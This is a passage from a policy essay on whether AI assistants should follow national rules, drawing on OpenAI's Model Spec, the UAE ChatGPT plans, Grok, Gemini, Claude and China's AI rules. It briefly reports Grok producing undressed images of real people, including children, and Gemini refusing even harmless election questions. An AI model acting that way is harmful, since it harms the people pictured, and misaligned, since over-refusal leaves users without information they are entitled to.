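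In the United States, 21.5% tolerated political deepfakes, according to Reason. Comparing that with a hypothetical country of the same size at the 38% maximum gives a between-country variance (B) of about 0.007 and a within-country variance (W) of about 0.20, so country would account for around 3% of the variation. The majority in both countries would vote against tolerating the deepfakes.

People seem to judge AI more strictly than they judge one another. Mchangama told Latham that most Americans would allow people to insult the flag, but far fewer would allow them to do it with AI-generated content, so opinions about human speech are a poor guide to what people want from AI. Those opinions differ sharply between countries on some subjects. *The Boundaries of Free Speech and a Free Press* (Pew Research Center, 2015) found that 64% of Canadians and 62% of Australians would allow speech that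 offended their own religion, while most people in the Middle East and Africa wanted the government to be able to restrict it. A developer that based its AI rules on these figures would probably overestimate how permissive Canadians want an assistant to be.

People in different countries agree more about severe content, as ESRB and PEGI did. Pew found that broad majorities in nearly every country supported letting the government stop public calls for violent protest. Poland was the only country where a majority would allow them. A ten-country survey described in the Technical University of Munich's *Global survey shows rejection of unrestricted freedom of expression* (2025) found that most people, including most Americans, wanted restrictions on physical threats on social media.

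The 33-country survey also contains a reversal like the one between *Call of Duty 2* and *The Sims 2*. Venezuela was among the countries with the most support for free speech in general, and Indonesia was among those with the least. But Madhyamam's *India ranks 24th in global free speech support index* lists Indonesia among the countries most tolerant of political deepfakes and Venezuela among the least tolerant. So a developer could not apply a single level of strictness to every subject within a country. If it localised at all, it would need a separate threshold for each kind of content, as Apple has for apps, and reliable evidence of opinion on each one.

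## How do AI companies handle national differences now?

Most large AI companies write one behaviour policy for the whole world and then make local exceptions to it. These exceptions usually come from a law, a regulator's threat or a government that wants its own version of the product, and rarely from public opinion. China is different because the state dictates much of the policy.

### Where a local rule can go

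A developer can apply a national rule at five points, and each suits a different kind of rule.

| Method | What it can change | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Dialect, tone, political outlook, what the model refuses | Change overnight, or guarantee any single answer |
| Standing instructions | Almost any default, within minutes | Override the developer's fixed rules |
| Filters | Whether a request or an answer gets through | Make an answer more balanced |
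| Geoblocking | Whether a feature exists in a country | Separate harmful uses of the feature from harmless ones |
| Not offering the product | Whether a country gets the assistant at all | Stop people from using a rival |

Further training changes a model more than the other methods do. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that OpenAI adds another round of training to the finished model, because retraining from scratch for each country would cost too much. To improve the model's use of a dialect, for instance, OpenAI can make small adjustments that draw on samples of the dialect in the original training data. This would presumably help less with a dialect that hardly appears in that data.

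Standing instructions are quicker to write, and OpenAI's rules leave room for local ones. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority. "Root" rules are the same for every copy of the model. Below them is a "system" level, where OpenAI can vary its rules by product or by user characteristics, such as age. Rules that vary by country would fit at this level too. Users may not know that such instructions exist, so someone who gets a more guarded answer in one country than in another can't tell whether an instruction caused it.

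Information about filters is even harder to find. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec describes only the model, not the whole product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. The Spec therefore doesn't show which filters run in which country.

Withdrawing a product can be a step in a negotiation. In spring 2023, OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy for about four weeks after the data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. OpenAI restored the service with new privacy options and a question about the user's age.

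Of these methods, only training still works once people download a model and run it on their own computers. Albergotti sees a commercial risk here for companies like OpenAI, because users in countries with strict censorship may switch to open models.

### OpenAI's promises about localisation

OpenAI set out its rules on localisation in the Model Spec and in a statement of February 2026. It revised the Spec in October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the "red-line principles", the commitments that matter most here, were unchanged.

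Some of these principles apply to every deployment of OpenAI's models. The company will not let anyone use its models for serious harms such as terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out manipulating or excluding people at scale and eroding their participation in civic life, and it commits to protecting users' privacy. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) confirms that these principles also cover OpenAI for Countries, its programme for governments that want local versions.

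OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, chiefly ChatGPT. It says people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and be able to find out the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It also says localisation must not override any principle in the Spec that ranks above a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule, unless the law requires it.

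Suppose a country forbids criticism of its king, and a user there asks ChatGPT how well he has ruled. Without that law, localisation could change the language and tone of the answer but not the facts or their balance. Because of the law, ChatGPT may leave out the criticism, but OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will state in the response what type of information is missing and why. The user will then know to look for it elsewhere. OpenAI also promises to mark added information, which would include an official statement required by law.

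Game publishers rarely give such notices, and the drug in *Fallout 3* was renamed without one. A notice lets users object to a restriction or work out that a neighbouring country doesn't have it.

The Model Spec, however, is somewhat less strict than the February statement. The Spec exempts legal compliance without limiting what a law may demand, while the statement mentions only leaving information out or adding it. If a country's law required ChatGPT to say that a disputed island had always belonged to that country, ChatGPT could not present this as fact under the statement, because localisation cannot alter the substance of an answer. Under the Spec's exemption, it arguably could. The statement also promises a notice in each affected response, whereas in the Spec OpenAI commits more loosely to "further transparency" when it adapts the model in significant ways, for example because of local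 laws.

In March 2026, OpenAI also described a commitment never to use system messages, the standing instructions given to a model, to deliberately compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. This commitment does not cover filters or further training, either of which could make answers just as one-sided. The February statement does cover them, because it applies to the answer the user gets, however it was produced.

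According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's October 2026 revision also puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws", and less on physical harm, in explaining what root rules should prevent. Mowshowitz considers this a bad change. It may make little difference in practice, since the older version already listed breaking the law among the things to prevent. But a model that gives more weight to the law has to determine which country's law applies, which is hard when the user, the company and the computers are in three different countries.

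### A version of ChatGPT for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its February statement, Semafor reported that the company was building a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the country's government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

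That last claim comes from one unnamed person and describes what the customer wanted, not what OpenAI had agreed to. But the customer was in a strong position. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser. An investment company backed by G42 had bought OpenAI shares a few months earlier, and OpenAI was trying to raise another $50 billion.

OpenAI also planned to keep offering the global version of ChatGPT in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer. The Spec encourages business customers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer promises but does not require it. A government version would most likely be treated the same way, so people in the UAE could use two products covered by different promises.

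| Promise | Global ChatGPT in the UAE | Version for the UAE government |
|---|---|---|
| No help with persecution or mass surveillance | Yes | Yes |
| No manipulation at scale | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of users' privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Yes | Encouraged, not required |
| No change to the balance of facts | Yes, with an exception for legal compliance | Encouraged, not required |
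| A notice when legal requirements remove content | Yes | Encouraged, not required |

OpenAI's usage policies also apply to organisations, and its contract with G42 could add promises that neither company has published. Under the published rules alone, though, the government version could leave out criticism of the monarchy without disclosing the omission. It could also favour one side, because the organisation deploying a model may explicitly instruct it to override its default of objectivity.

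A chatbot that promotes a government's political views could still break the rule against manipulation at scale, depending on who uses it. A civil servant who drafts a minister's speech with an assistant that supports the monarchy is not being manipulated, because speaking for the government is part of the job. Schoolchildren who are given the same chatbot as a neutral source of knowledge might well be. OpenAI's published principles do not distinguish between these uses, and the company would have to do so for any government that wanted a chatbot to share its political outlook.

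OpenAI gives two reasons for leaving organisations so much freedom, and they fit governments less well than businesses. It expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose to competitors in an open market. But a ministry doesn't compete for its employees, and a state school hardly competes for its pupils. OpenAI also says that users can always use its consumer products for a transparent experience. This reason is better, as long as ChatGPT stays available in the UAE and people know that the government's version may differ from it.

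The notices could also cause problems. Albergotti gives a hypothetical example in which a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and ChatGPT tells a user who asks about gay rights that the request violates the law. Asking about gay rights isn't promotion, so the refusal would go further than the law. ChatGPT would also be wrongly telling the user that asking was illegal, which could frighten people in a country that punishes speech. OpenAI's promise is more careful, because it describes a notice about the information removed, not an accusation about the request.

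In November 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one is a five-year deal with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. It is unclear whether these agreements include the chatbot that Semafor described. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that a senior Abu Dhabi official dated the partnership with OpenAI to early 2026. This fits the timing of Semafor's report but is weak evidence of a connection. The inclusion of schools matters more, because the models would reach pupils, who are far less able than government staff to recognise a political slant.

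The first project is much less controversial. Officials are turning Abu Dhabi's regulations into a form that AI systems can read and use to help check applications for permits and certificates. A pilot already covers food imports. Every assessment can be traced to a particular rule, and officials make the final decision. The model applies local law without a different behaviour policy. OpenAI's pilot in Estonia is similarly mild. It gives students a ChatGPT adapted to the national curriculum and local teaching methods.

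Abu Dhabi's project runs its computing in data centres inside the UAE. This determines where the data is and which authorities can access the machines, but it does not by itself change the AI's answers.

### Grok and the images of real people

xAI, the developer of the assistant Grok, had to write a localisation rule in the middle of a scandal. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women and in some cases children, and Grok was posting the results in public. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so a day later. These blocks worked like a refused classification, because people in both countries lost every use of Grok on account of one.

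A few days later, X announced two restrictions on Grok's image tools, one worldwide and one based on local law. Nobody in any country could use Grok on X to edit photos of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. X would also geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images were illegal.

X did not explain why it treated edits more strictly. One possible reason is that users can upload a photo of anyone, including a classmate or colleague, while a model working from a written description can mostly depict only people whose faces were in its training data, such as celebrities. If so, the worldwide rule protects the people least able to defend themselves. But a humiliating picture of a singer can also do harm, and the singer cannot tell whether Grok edited a photo or generated the picture from a description.

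Geoblocking also leaves most of the harm in place in a case like this, where the harm crosses borders. It restricts users by location, but the person harmed is the one in the picture, who may live in another country. A user in a country without such a law could still generate an image of a Malaysian actor and post it on X for Malaysians to see. Rockstar's edit to *Grand Theft Auto VI* didn't have this problem, because an Australian rule about drug rewards concerns only what Australian players do.

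Malaysia lifted its block later in January and Indonesia did so in early February, after the company promised further safeguards. Both countries got changes that they could not have secured by complaining alone, and the ban on edits also applied to users in every other country. One country's pressure can therefore change a worldwide policy even if the company never adopts the strictest rule as a principle. It is hard to say how much Malaysia and Indonesia contributed, because regulators in Britain and the European Union were pressing X at the same time.

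The EU then amended its AI Act to ban AI "nudification" apps. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026. X's restriction refers to places where an image is illegal and doesn't list countries, so the geoblock should expand to match new laws like this one without anyone having to rewrite the rule. But somebody still has to decide which images each law covers. A picture of a politician in swimwear is not necessarily nudification, so it may remain legal in one EU country and illegal in another.

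### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes one character for Claude everywhere and has no country-specific chapters. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude therefore handles national differences mostly through its own judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to respect the many ways people live and to be wary of making the world more uniform. On contested political questions, Claude should give balanced information by default, but where the evidence is clear it should state the facts plainly, even if some people won't like them.

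Businesses that build products on Claude may change many of these defaults, and a business in one country could use that freedom to follow local custom. It cannot stop Claude from telling users that there is something it won't help with, so that they can seek help elsewhere, though Claude does not have to say why. This notice is weaker than the one OpenAI promises in ChatGPT, but it applies more widely because it also covers users of other companies' products. A government version of Claude might be exempt, because the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that it has trained some specialised models that do not fully fit the document.

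Anthropic also does not offer Claude in some places, including China. In September 2025 it extended the restriction to companies in any country that are majority-owned by firms from those places, so a Chinese company's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore cannot get access either.

Google's guidelines for its Gemini app are likewise one general list of things to avoid, such as dangerous instructions, gore and sexually explicit material. The clearest national exception came in March 2024, when Google said that Gemini would stop answering many questions about elections in countries holding one that year, including India and the United States. A few weeks earlier, an Indian minister had accused Gemini of breaking the law with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

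The rule applied country by country, but so many countries voted in 2024 that it covered a large part of the world. It was also so broad that a voter who asked where to find a polling station could get the same refusal as one who asked for a judgement on a candidate, and Google sent both to its search engine. Refusing a whole subject is much easier than writing a good answer for each country, so a company under pressure from several governments will be tempted to refuse.

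Meta has made national exceptions through its licences. It lets others download its Llama models, so it cannot afterwards control them with filters or standing instructions. When it released versions that could process images, Llama 3.2 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025, it did not license them to people or companies based in the EU. Meta had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Europeans could still use products that companies elsewhere had built with the models, so the restriction mainly affected European developers and did little to protect European users from the models' output. Meta's conditions of use also forbid breaking the law, so developers who deploy a model must find out what the law is in each country.

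### China's content rules

China has written rules for what generative AI may produce. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. They also forbid terrorism, obscenity and ethnic hatred, which companies elsewhere also restrict. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it and correct the model, for example with further training. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

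The Chinese authorities also published a technical standard in February 2024 that sets out how developers should test for compliance. A developer needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those in a test. The standard also limits over-refusal, but only for questions that the authorities consider acceptable. The developer needs at least 500 of these, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those in a test. They must include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics altogether, as Gemini did with elections.

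The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model there but does not offer it to the Chinese public. A Chinese developer can therefore legally follow one behaviour policy at home and another abroad.

The rules can still spread if the developer builds them into the model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model as an app and as a download. In the app, answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 sometimes appeared and then vanished, which suggests that a filter was checking the output. People who ran the downloaded model avoided the filter but still received refusals or official positions on some questions, because those came from the training. This included users in Europe and America, where the Chinese law that had shaped the model did not apply. A month later,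 the American company Perplexity released a copy that it had trained further to answer those questions.

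## What does a single worldwide policy cost?

A single worldwide policy has few drawbacks where people in different countries want much the same thing from an assistant, as they seem to for everyday requests. The drawbacks are more serious where the policy applies the values of a few countries to all the others, and most serious where a government blocks the product because of it. The advantages are easiest to see in social networks, which have had worldwide rules for much longer than AI companies have.

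### What uniformity buys

Under one policy, a user who moves from Lagos to Oslo keeps the same assistant, and two people who ask the same question get answers under the same rules. Facebook claimed similar consistency for its social network in *Updating the Values That Inform Our Community Standards*, where its head of global policy management wrote that the company had spent more than a decade "applying our policies consistently and fairly around the world" (Bickert, 2019).

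Outsiders can also check one document more easily than forty. If each country had its own version, somebody would have to read all of them and test the model against each. Researchers would probably do this for the United States and Germany, but perhaps nobody would for Laos.

A single policy also gives governments fewer opportunities to demand changes. Kaye (2018), writing as the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, reports in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* that Pakistan's three-year ban on YouTube compelled Google to set up a local version that was open to government demands for removals. Once a company has a separate version for a country, it can no longer object that a change there would affect users everywhere.

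But a government that does get a single policy changed gains much more, because the change applies in every country. Kaye explains that companies generally remove illegal content only where it is illegal, but generally remove content that breaks their own rules everywhere. Governments increasingly report content under the company's rules instead of going to court. The pressure on Grok, which Malaysia and Indonesia blocked, similarly ended in a restriction for users in every country.

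One popular argument for worldwide rules applies less to AI than to social media. Bickert has also written that social media needs global standards because it is borderless (quoted in douek, 2021, *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*). People in Poland can read a post from Brazil, so two sets of rules would conflict, whereas two people can use an AI assistant under different rules without ever noticing each other.

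### Whose values the policy starts from

When a developer has written no rule for a question, a model's answer reflects the text it learned from and the people who rated its replies. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions with each country's answers, and compared a model's answers with them. The model came closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a later study of five GPT models, which found all five closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

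Newer models still lean this way. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, across ten countries and seven languages. An AI judge scored the 840 responses for individualism, which roughly means putting a person's own wishes ahead of the family's or group's. The study compared these scores with each country's answers to the World Values Survey. Overall, the models scored 0.76 points more individualist than the countries, with gaps of 1.85 points in Nigeria and 0.82 in India. Claude and GPT-5.4 had almost identical gaps, and Gemini's was somewhat smaller.

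Many responses do not follow the lean. If the study's test covered all 840 responses, its test statistic (t = 15.65) implies that the differences between responses and countries had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If those differences were also normally distributed, about three in ten responses would have been less individualist than the country they were compared with. The lean was strongest in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and it reversed in dilemmas about authority at work.

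A gap between a model and a national average isn't necessarily a fault. A Nigerian who asks an assistant about marrying against their parents' wishes may well be less traditional than the average Nigerian. And if most people in a country said in a survey that wives should obey their husbands, few developers would want their model to agree. The finding is still awkward for a developer that describes its policy as neutral, because the model's advice has a slant that nobody chose.

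The cause is uncertain. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese models also lean towards American values, and only slightly less when given a Chinese identity or Chinese prompts. Chinese developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek, but that would not explain why the American models lean that way.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found the same Western clustering in models from the United States, Europe and China and in a Saudi-Chinese one, but questions whether the test is valid. AceGPT-7B, a model trained further to represent Arabic-speaking culture, did not move towards Arab values, as it should have if training text explained the clustering. In the usual test, models answer ten survey questions in English, and researchers reduce the answers to a position on a two-dimensional map.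 This criticism applies less to the study of dilemmas, which used seven languages and longer responses. However, that study relied on an AI judge, which may share the lean it was supposed to measure.

Models seem to differ more on politics. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites work by Buyl and colleagues, who found that the ideology of 19 models varied with their region of origin. They concluded that "maximal neutrality" may be "fundamentally impossible to achieve". A Chinese model could therefore express typically American views on raising children but typically Chinese views on Taiwan.

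A single policy also doesn't guarantee that people who write in different languages get the same treatment. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested models in 16 languages and found that the position the models treated as politically neutral shifted with the language of the prompt. The shifts do not look like adaptation to local culture. A gap between two languages on one topic could shrink or reverse on another. The study also grouped the languages by these shifts and found that the groups barely matched a well-known division of the world into civilisations, such as Western, Islamic and Hindu. Across 330 ways of running the analysis, the median score was 0.03 on an index where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

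### How much of this cost localisation would remove

The earlier formula for what national policies can achieve assumed that a single policy sits at the world average. If it sits at a distance b from that average, the average dissatisfaction rises from B + W to

B + W + b²

In the earlier example of two equally large countries whose average ideals are 4 and 6, with B = 1 and W = 4, a single policy set at 5 leaves an average dissatisfaction of 5. If the developer comes from the second country and sets the policy at 6, average dissatisfaction rises to 6, with 4 at home and 8 abroad. Separate national policies would reduce it to 4, but moving the single policy to 5 would achieve half of that reduction. A developer whose defaults lean towards one part of the world should therefore try to correct this before concluding that it needs a policy for each country.

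Telling the model which country the user lives in is a cruder correction. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* found that it brought the later GPT models' answers closer to public opinion in 71% to 81% of countries, but did not help in the rest. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some prompts improved the average match but made it worse for particular countries. In the study of dilemmas, Japan was the only country where the models were less individualist than the public, by 0.43 points, because they relied on an old stereotype.

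Models also produce too little variety. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that simulated survey answers were much more alike than real people's. Even a model that perfectly matched a country's average would not change W.

### Where the policy is illegal

A single policy will eventually allow something that a country forbids. The company may then be fined. Kaye describes a 2017 German law that threatened large social networks with substantial penalties if they failed to remove certain illegal content within very short deadlines. Kaye also describes reports of heavy fines for China's biggest platforms. The government may also block the product, or the company may leave the country.

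The company pays any fine, but a block or withdrawal mostly hurts users, who lose the whole product, as happened with Grok. A Pakistani who wanted to watch chemistry lectures during the YouTube ban had no part in the dispute over offensive videos. A developer that refuses on principle to adapt its assistant should take this loss into account, which grows as people rely more on assistants for work and study.

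Social networks, like AI companies, therefore seldom apply a single policy without exceptions. In 2020, for example, Thailand ordered Facebook to block a group with a million members that criticised the king, which is a crime there. Facebook blocked the group within Thailand and said it would challenge the order. Its worldwide rules stayed the same, and people abroad could still read the group.

A single policy with narrow legal exceptions can look much like a localised policy to a user in Bangkok. But a company with a localised policy can change an answer because it believes Thais would prefer the change, while a company with a single policy must name a law that requires it, and others can dispute whether the law does. Kaye recommends that companies insist on written demands with a valid legal basis, interpret them narrowly and explore every legal way to challenge the problematic ones.

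### Facebook's worldwide rules

A developer can write the single policy according to its own judgement, as Facebook did with its Community Standards. By 2018 these applied to about 2.2 billion regular users, 87% of them outside the United States, according to Harvard Law School's *The view from inside Facebook*. The US English text was the master copy, according to Facebook's *Community Standards* (2021). Facebook's *Explaining Our Community Standards and Approach to Government Requests* (2015) acknowledged that it was challenging to meet a diverse global community's needs with one set of standards, especially for hate speech.

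For years, outsiders could not check Facebook's rules properly because the company published only a condensed version. In April 2018 it released the 27-page internal guidelines that its moderators used. *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (Bickert, 2018) also announced that users could begin to appeal decisions about individual posts. A single policy makes scrutiny easier only if the company publishes all of it.

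Fortune's *Facebook tries to bring more transparency to opaque set of guidelines* (2018) quotes Bickert as saying that people in different parts of the world, and people sitting in the same room, often define words like "bullying" and "threat" very differently. Facebook had evidently found the same pattern as the survey researchers.

Two of the best-known failures were Facebook's. In 2016, it removed a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then restored it after protests. In Myanmar, it left up content that contributed to the genocide against the Rohingya. Di Stefano (2025), in *International human rights law in content moderation*, uses the two cases as examples of removing too much and too little.

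Neither failure shows that Facebook needed different rules for different countries. An exception for historical photographs would have made as much sense in Norway as in Vietnam. Facebook said in 2015 that it had always banned hate speech, so the main problem in Myanmar was enforcement, which required moderators who could read Burmese and recognise a local slur. A company with uniform rules doesn't have to write a policy for each country, but it still needs people who know those countries.

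Facebook's requirement that people use their real names is a better argument against uniformity. The rule was the same for everyone, but Kaye reports that such requirements exposed activists who had used pseudonyms to protect themselves, and led to blocked accounts for drag performers and people whose names looked unusual to the company. A user in a safe democracy lost little by giving a real name, while a dissident elsewhere could be risking their life. Even so, a single rule that allowed pseudonyms would have protected both.

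A developer's judgement can also change quickly, and if it has a single worldwide policy, the rules then change for users everywhere. In February 2024, the think tank The Future of Free Speech examined six leading AI systems and found that excessively broad and vague rules often led to undue restrictions. The think tank's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) found that some of the models had become more open by April 2025. Like PEGI's new criteria, this shift probably had little to do with a change in public opinion.

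### Human rights law as the worldwide policy

In his 2018 report to the UN, Kaye proposed that online platforms base their worldwide rules on international human rights law. He argued that national laws don't suit a company with users in many countries, and that rules a company invents vary with its business model. By contrast, 170 states had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to seek, receive and share information across borders. The covenant lets states limit speech only through clear rules that serve a few listed purposes and go no further than necessary. Kaye wanted companies' own rules to meet the same test.

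Much of the proposal concerns procedure. Companies would assess the effect on people's rights before introducing a rule or launching a version of the product for one country. They would publish examples of their decisions, which would build up into a kind of case law. Users could appeal, perhaps to an independent council serving the whole industry.

Human rights law would help companies most when a government demands censorship. They could cite the government's own treaty obligations instead of company rules, which only express a preference. Even douek, who is sceptical of the wider project, finds this argument compelling, and notes that Facebook invoked human rights law in the Thai case.

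Another advantage of a legal standard for AI is that it does not depend on public opinion. Developers usually train models on people's preferences or on general ethical principles. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) points out that human rights treaties have legal force whatever a population prefers. If most people in a country wanted an assistant to refuse to help a religious minority, preference data would favour the refusal even though human rights law would not.

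The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, has applied human rights law to language models. It asked them to write flyers and poems criticising the authorities in various places and counted the refusals. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) warns that products built on many major models may be unintentionally spreading some governments' speech restrictions. Human rights law protects political criticism, so the answer here is fairly clear.

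### Is the law too general?

The main objection is that human rights law is clear mostly where companies don't need it. douek writes that Facebook should not need a treaty to know that inciting genocide is wrong. In harder cases, states and courts disagree. The EU's highest court has held that the law may require platforms to use automatic filters in some cases, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids restricting speech before publication. douek suggests asking whether a company's lawyer who consulted human rights law would ever feel compelled to adopt a rule the company would not have adopted anyway. If not, the company gains legitimacy from the law without being meaningfully constrained by it.

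A Dutch case shows that human rights law can leave room for opposite conclusions about a worldwide ban. Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete, is Saint Nicholas's companion in Dutch folklore and is traditionally played in blackface. In August 2020 Facebook banned blackface caricatures worldwide, and it later deleted a video of two adults dressed as the character. The Oversight Board ruled in April 2021 that human rights law would not allow a state to impose a general ban of this kind, but that Facebook had met its human rights responsibilities in imposing one. Dvoskin (2023) notes in *Expert Governance of Online Speech* that the Board acknowledged the opposite conclusion was possible.

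In reply, Di Stefano argues that all law develops through interpretation, and that open wording lets human rights law deal with problems its drafters never imagined. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights used the right to private and family life to rule that states must act against climate change. Kaye has also answered the objection by pointing out that companies can draw on decades of decisions by regional courts, national courts and UN bodies. On Black Pete, Di Stefano thinks a company's responsibilities may properly differ from a state's duties. That is reasonable, because a state can punish people for a video, while a platform that deletes it leaves them free to show it elsewhere.

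The reply rebuts the claim that human rights law is useless, but it doesn't show that the law can supply a single policy. Courts can work with open wording because states have given them the authority to settle what it means. An AI developer that interprets the treaties is still using its own judgement, and another developer could reach a different result in good faith. Di Stefano suspects that the complaint about vagueness is partly about who gets to decide. An independent body like the Oversight Board would help with that, though it could review only a tiny fraction of an assistant's answers.

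Automated tests could cover far more. *UDHRBench* (2026) uses an AI judge to check models against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The judge's verdicts closely matched those of human experts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real problems it found with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 89.8%. The Declaration is therefore specific enough for a machine to apply much as experts do. This result doesn't show whether experts from different countries would agree about a case like Black Pete.

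Human rights law also leaves out much of what an assistant does. When a Nigerian user asks about marriage, no treaty settles how much weight the assistant should give to their parents' wishes. A developer that adopted human rights law in full would still have to choose a default for that conversation or have the assistant ask the user.

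## What happens if the strictest rule applies everywhere?

Because countries are cautious about different things, a strictest-common policy is stricter than the rules of any single country.

### Three apps and a 15-year-old

Suppose one app has loot boxes, another has occasional simulated gambling, and a third has occasional realistic violence, but all three are otherwise harmless. Under the age thresholds Apple applies in four countries, a 15-year-old may use at least one of these apps in each country. If the strictest threshold for each feature applied in all four countries, the 15-year-old could use none of them.

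| Country | Loot boxes | Simulated gambling | Realistic violence | Apps a 15-year-old may use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16 | 18 | 13 | 1 |
| Brazil | 18 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| South Korea | All ages | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Vietnam | 12 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Strictest-common policy | 18 | 18 | 16 | 0 |

Australia's and Vietnam's rules together are enough to produce this result. An Australian 15-year-old may use only the app with violence, and a Vietnamese 15-year-old may use only the one with loot boxes. A policy that adopts both countries' restrictions therefore rules out all three apps.

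In the earlier formula for ratings, T(d, c) was the threshold for descriptor d in country c. A strictest-common policy replaces it with

S(d) = max { T(d, c) : c is a country served }

When the developer enters another country, S(d) becomes the higher of its old value and the new country's threshold, so it can never fall. A country that relaxes its rules lowers S(d) only if its threshold was higher than every other country's. If Australia stopped restricting loot boxes, the policy would still follow Brazil's threshold of 18.

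The effect grows quickly with the number of countries. If each country had a 2% chance of forbidding a given kind of content, independently of the others, that content would have a 36% chance of being allowed under a policy for 50 countries and a 2% chance under a policy for 190. Governments copy one another, so the actual decline would be slower.

Applying the strictest rule everywhere also spreads mistakes that make one country's rule too strict. For example, the apparent error in Apple's Brazilian list would raise the worldwide age rating for infrequent guns from 12, Vietnam's rating, to 16.

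Apple's Australian age threshold for apps with loot boxes was 15 until June 2026, when Apple dropped its 15+ category there and moved the affected apps to 16+, as 9to5Mac reported. Australian 15-year-olds lost access to those apps because Apple changed its categories, and a developer that applied the new threshold everywhere would also shut out 15-year-olds in other countries.

Governments could exploit such a policy. A law against criticising a king normally affects people in his country. If a developer had promised to follow the strictest rule everywhere, the same law would stop its assistant from criticising him to users in Canada.

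### When no rule is the strictest

Sometimes countries forbid opposite things. India makes it an offence to publish a map of India that departs from the official survey, and China requires online maps to follow its own official borders. Both countries claim Arunachal Pradesh, a state that India governs. An assistant can obey both laws by refusing to draw any map that includes the state, so a strictest-common policy is still possible, but then users in every country are refused those maps.

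Refusing doesn't help when a law requires the company to do something. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. EU data protection law generally gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A strict rule about evidence would require OpenAI to keep a conversation that a strict rule about privacy would require it to delete, so the company could not resolve this conflict by choosing the stricter rule. The EU right has an exception for legal claims, so a court might have found a way to reconcile the two duties, and the US court lifted the general requirement that autumn.

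Social networks face a similar conflict over content. A 2021 Texas law forbids the largest networks from removing posts because of their viewpoint, while German law makes Holocaust denial a crime and can require networks to take it down. In 2024 the US Supreme Court sent a challenge to the Texas law back to the lower courts without deciding whether the law was constitutional. If both laws apply, a network would break the Texas law by removing Holocaust denial worldwide and German law by leaving it up everywhere. A localised policy of blocking it only in Germany would come closest to satisfying both.

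China's standard for testing AI models also limits how often a model can refuse questions it should answer, so a model that followed every other country's political prohibitions could refuse too often to pass.

### Can one country's rule bind everyone?

American courts faced this problem soon after the web became popular. In 1998, Congress made it a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison, for commercial websites to let children see material "harmful to minors". Whether material was harmful depended partly on "contemporary community standards", which differ between New York and a conservative small town. Websites at the time had no practical way to admit readers from one but not the other. A federal appeals court concluded that websites would have to put an age check in front of anything that "the most puritan of communities" might consider harmful, and held the law probably unconstitutional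 for this reason alone.

In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that the reliance on community standards was not enough by itself to condemn the law. The justices in the majority gave conflicting reasons:

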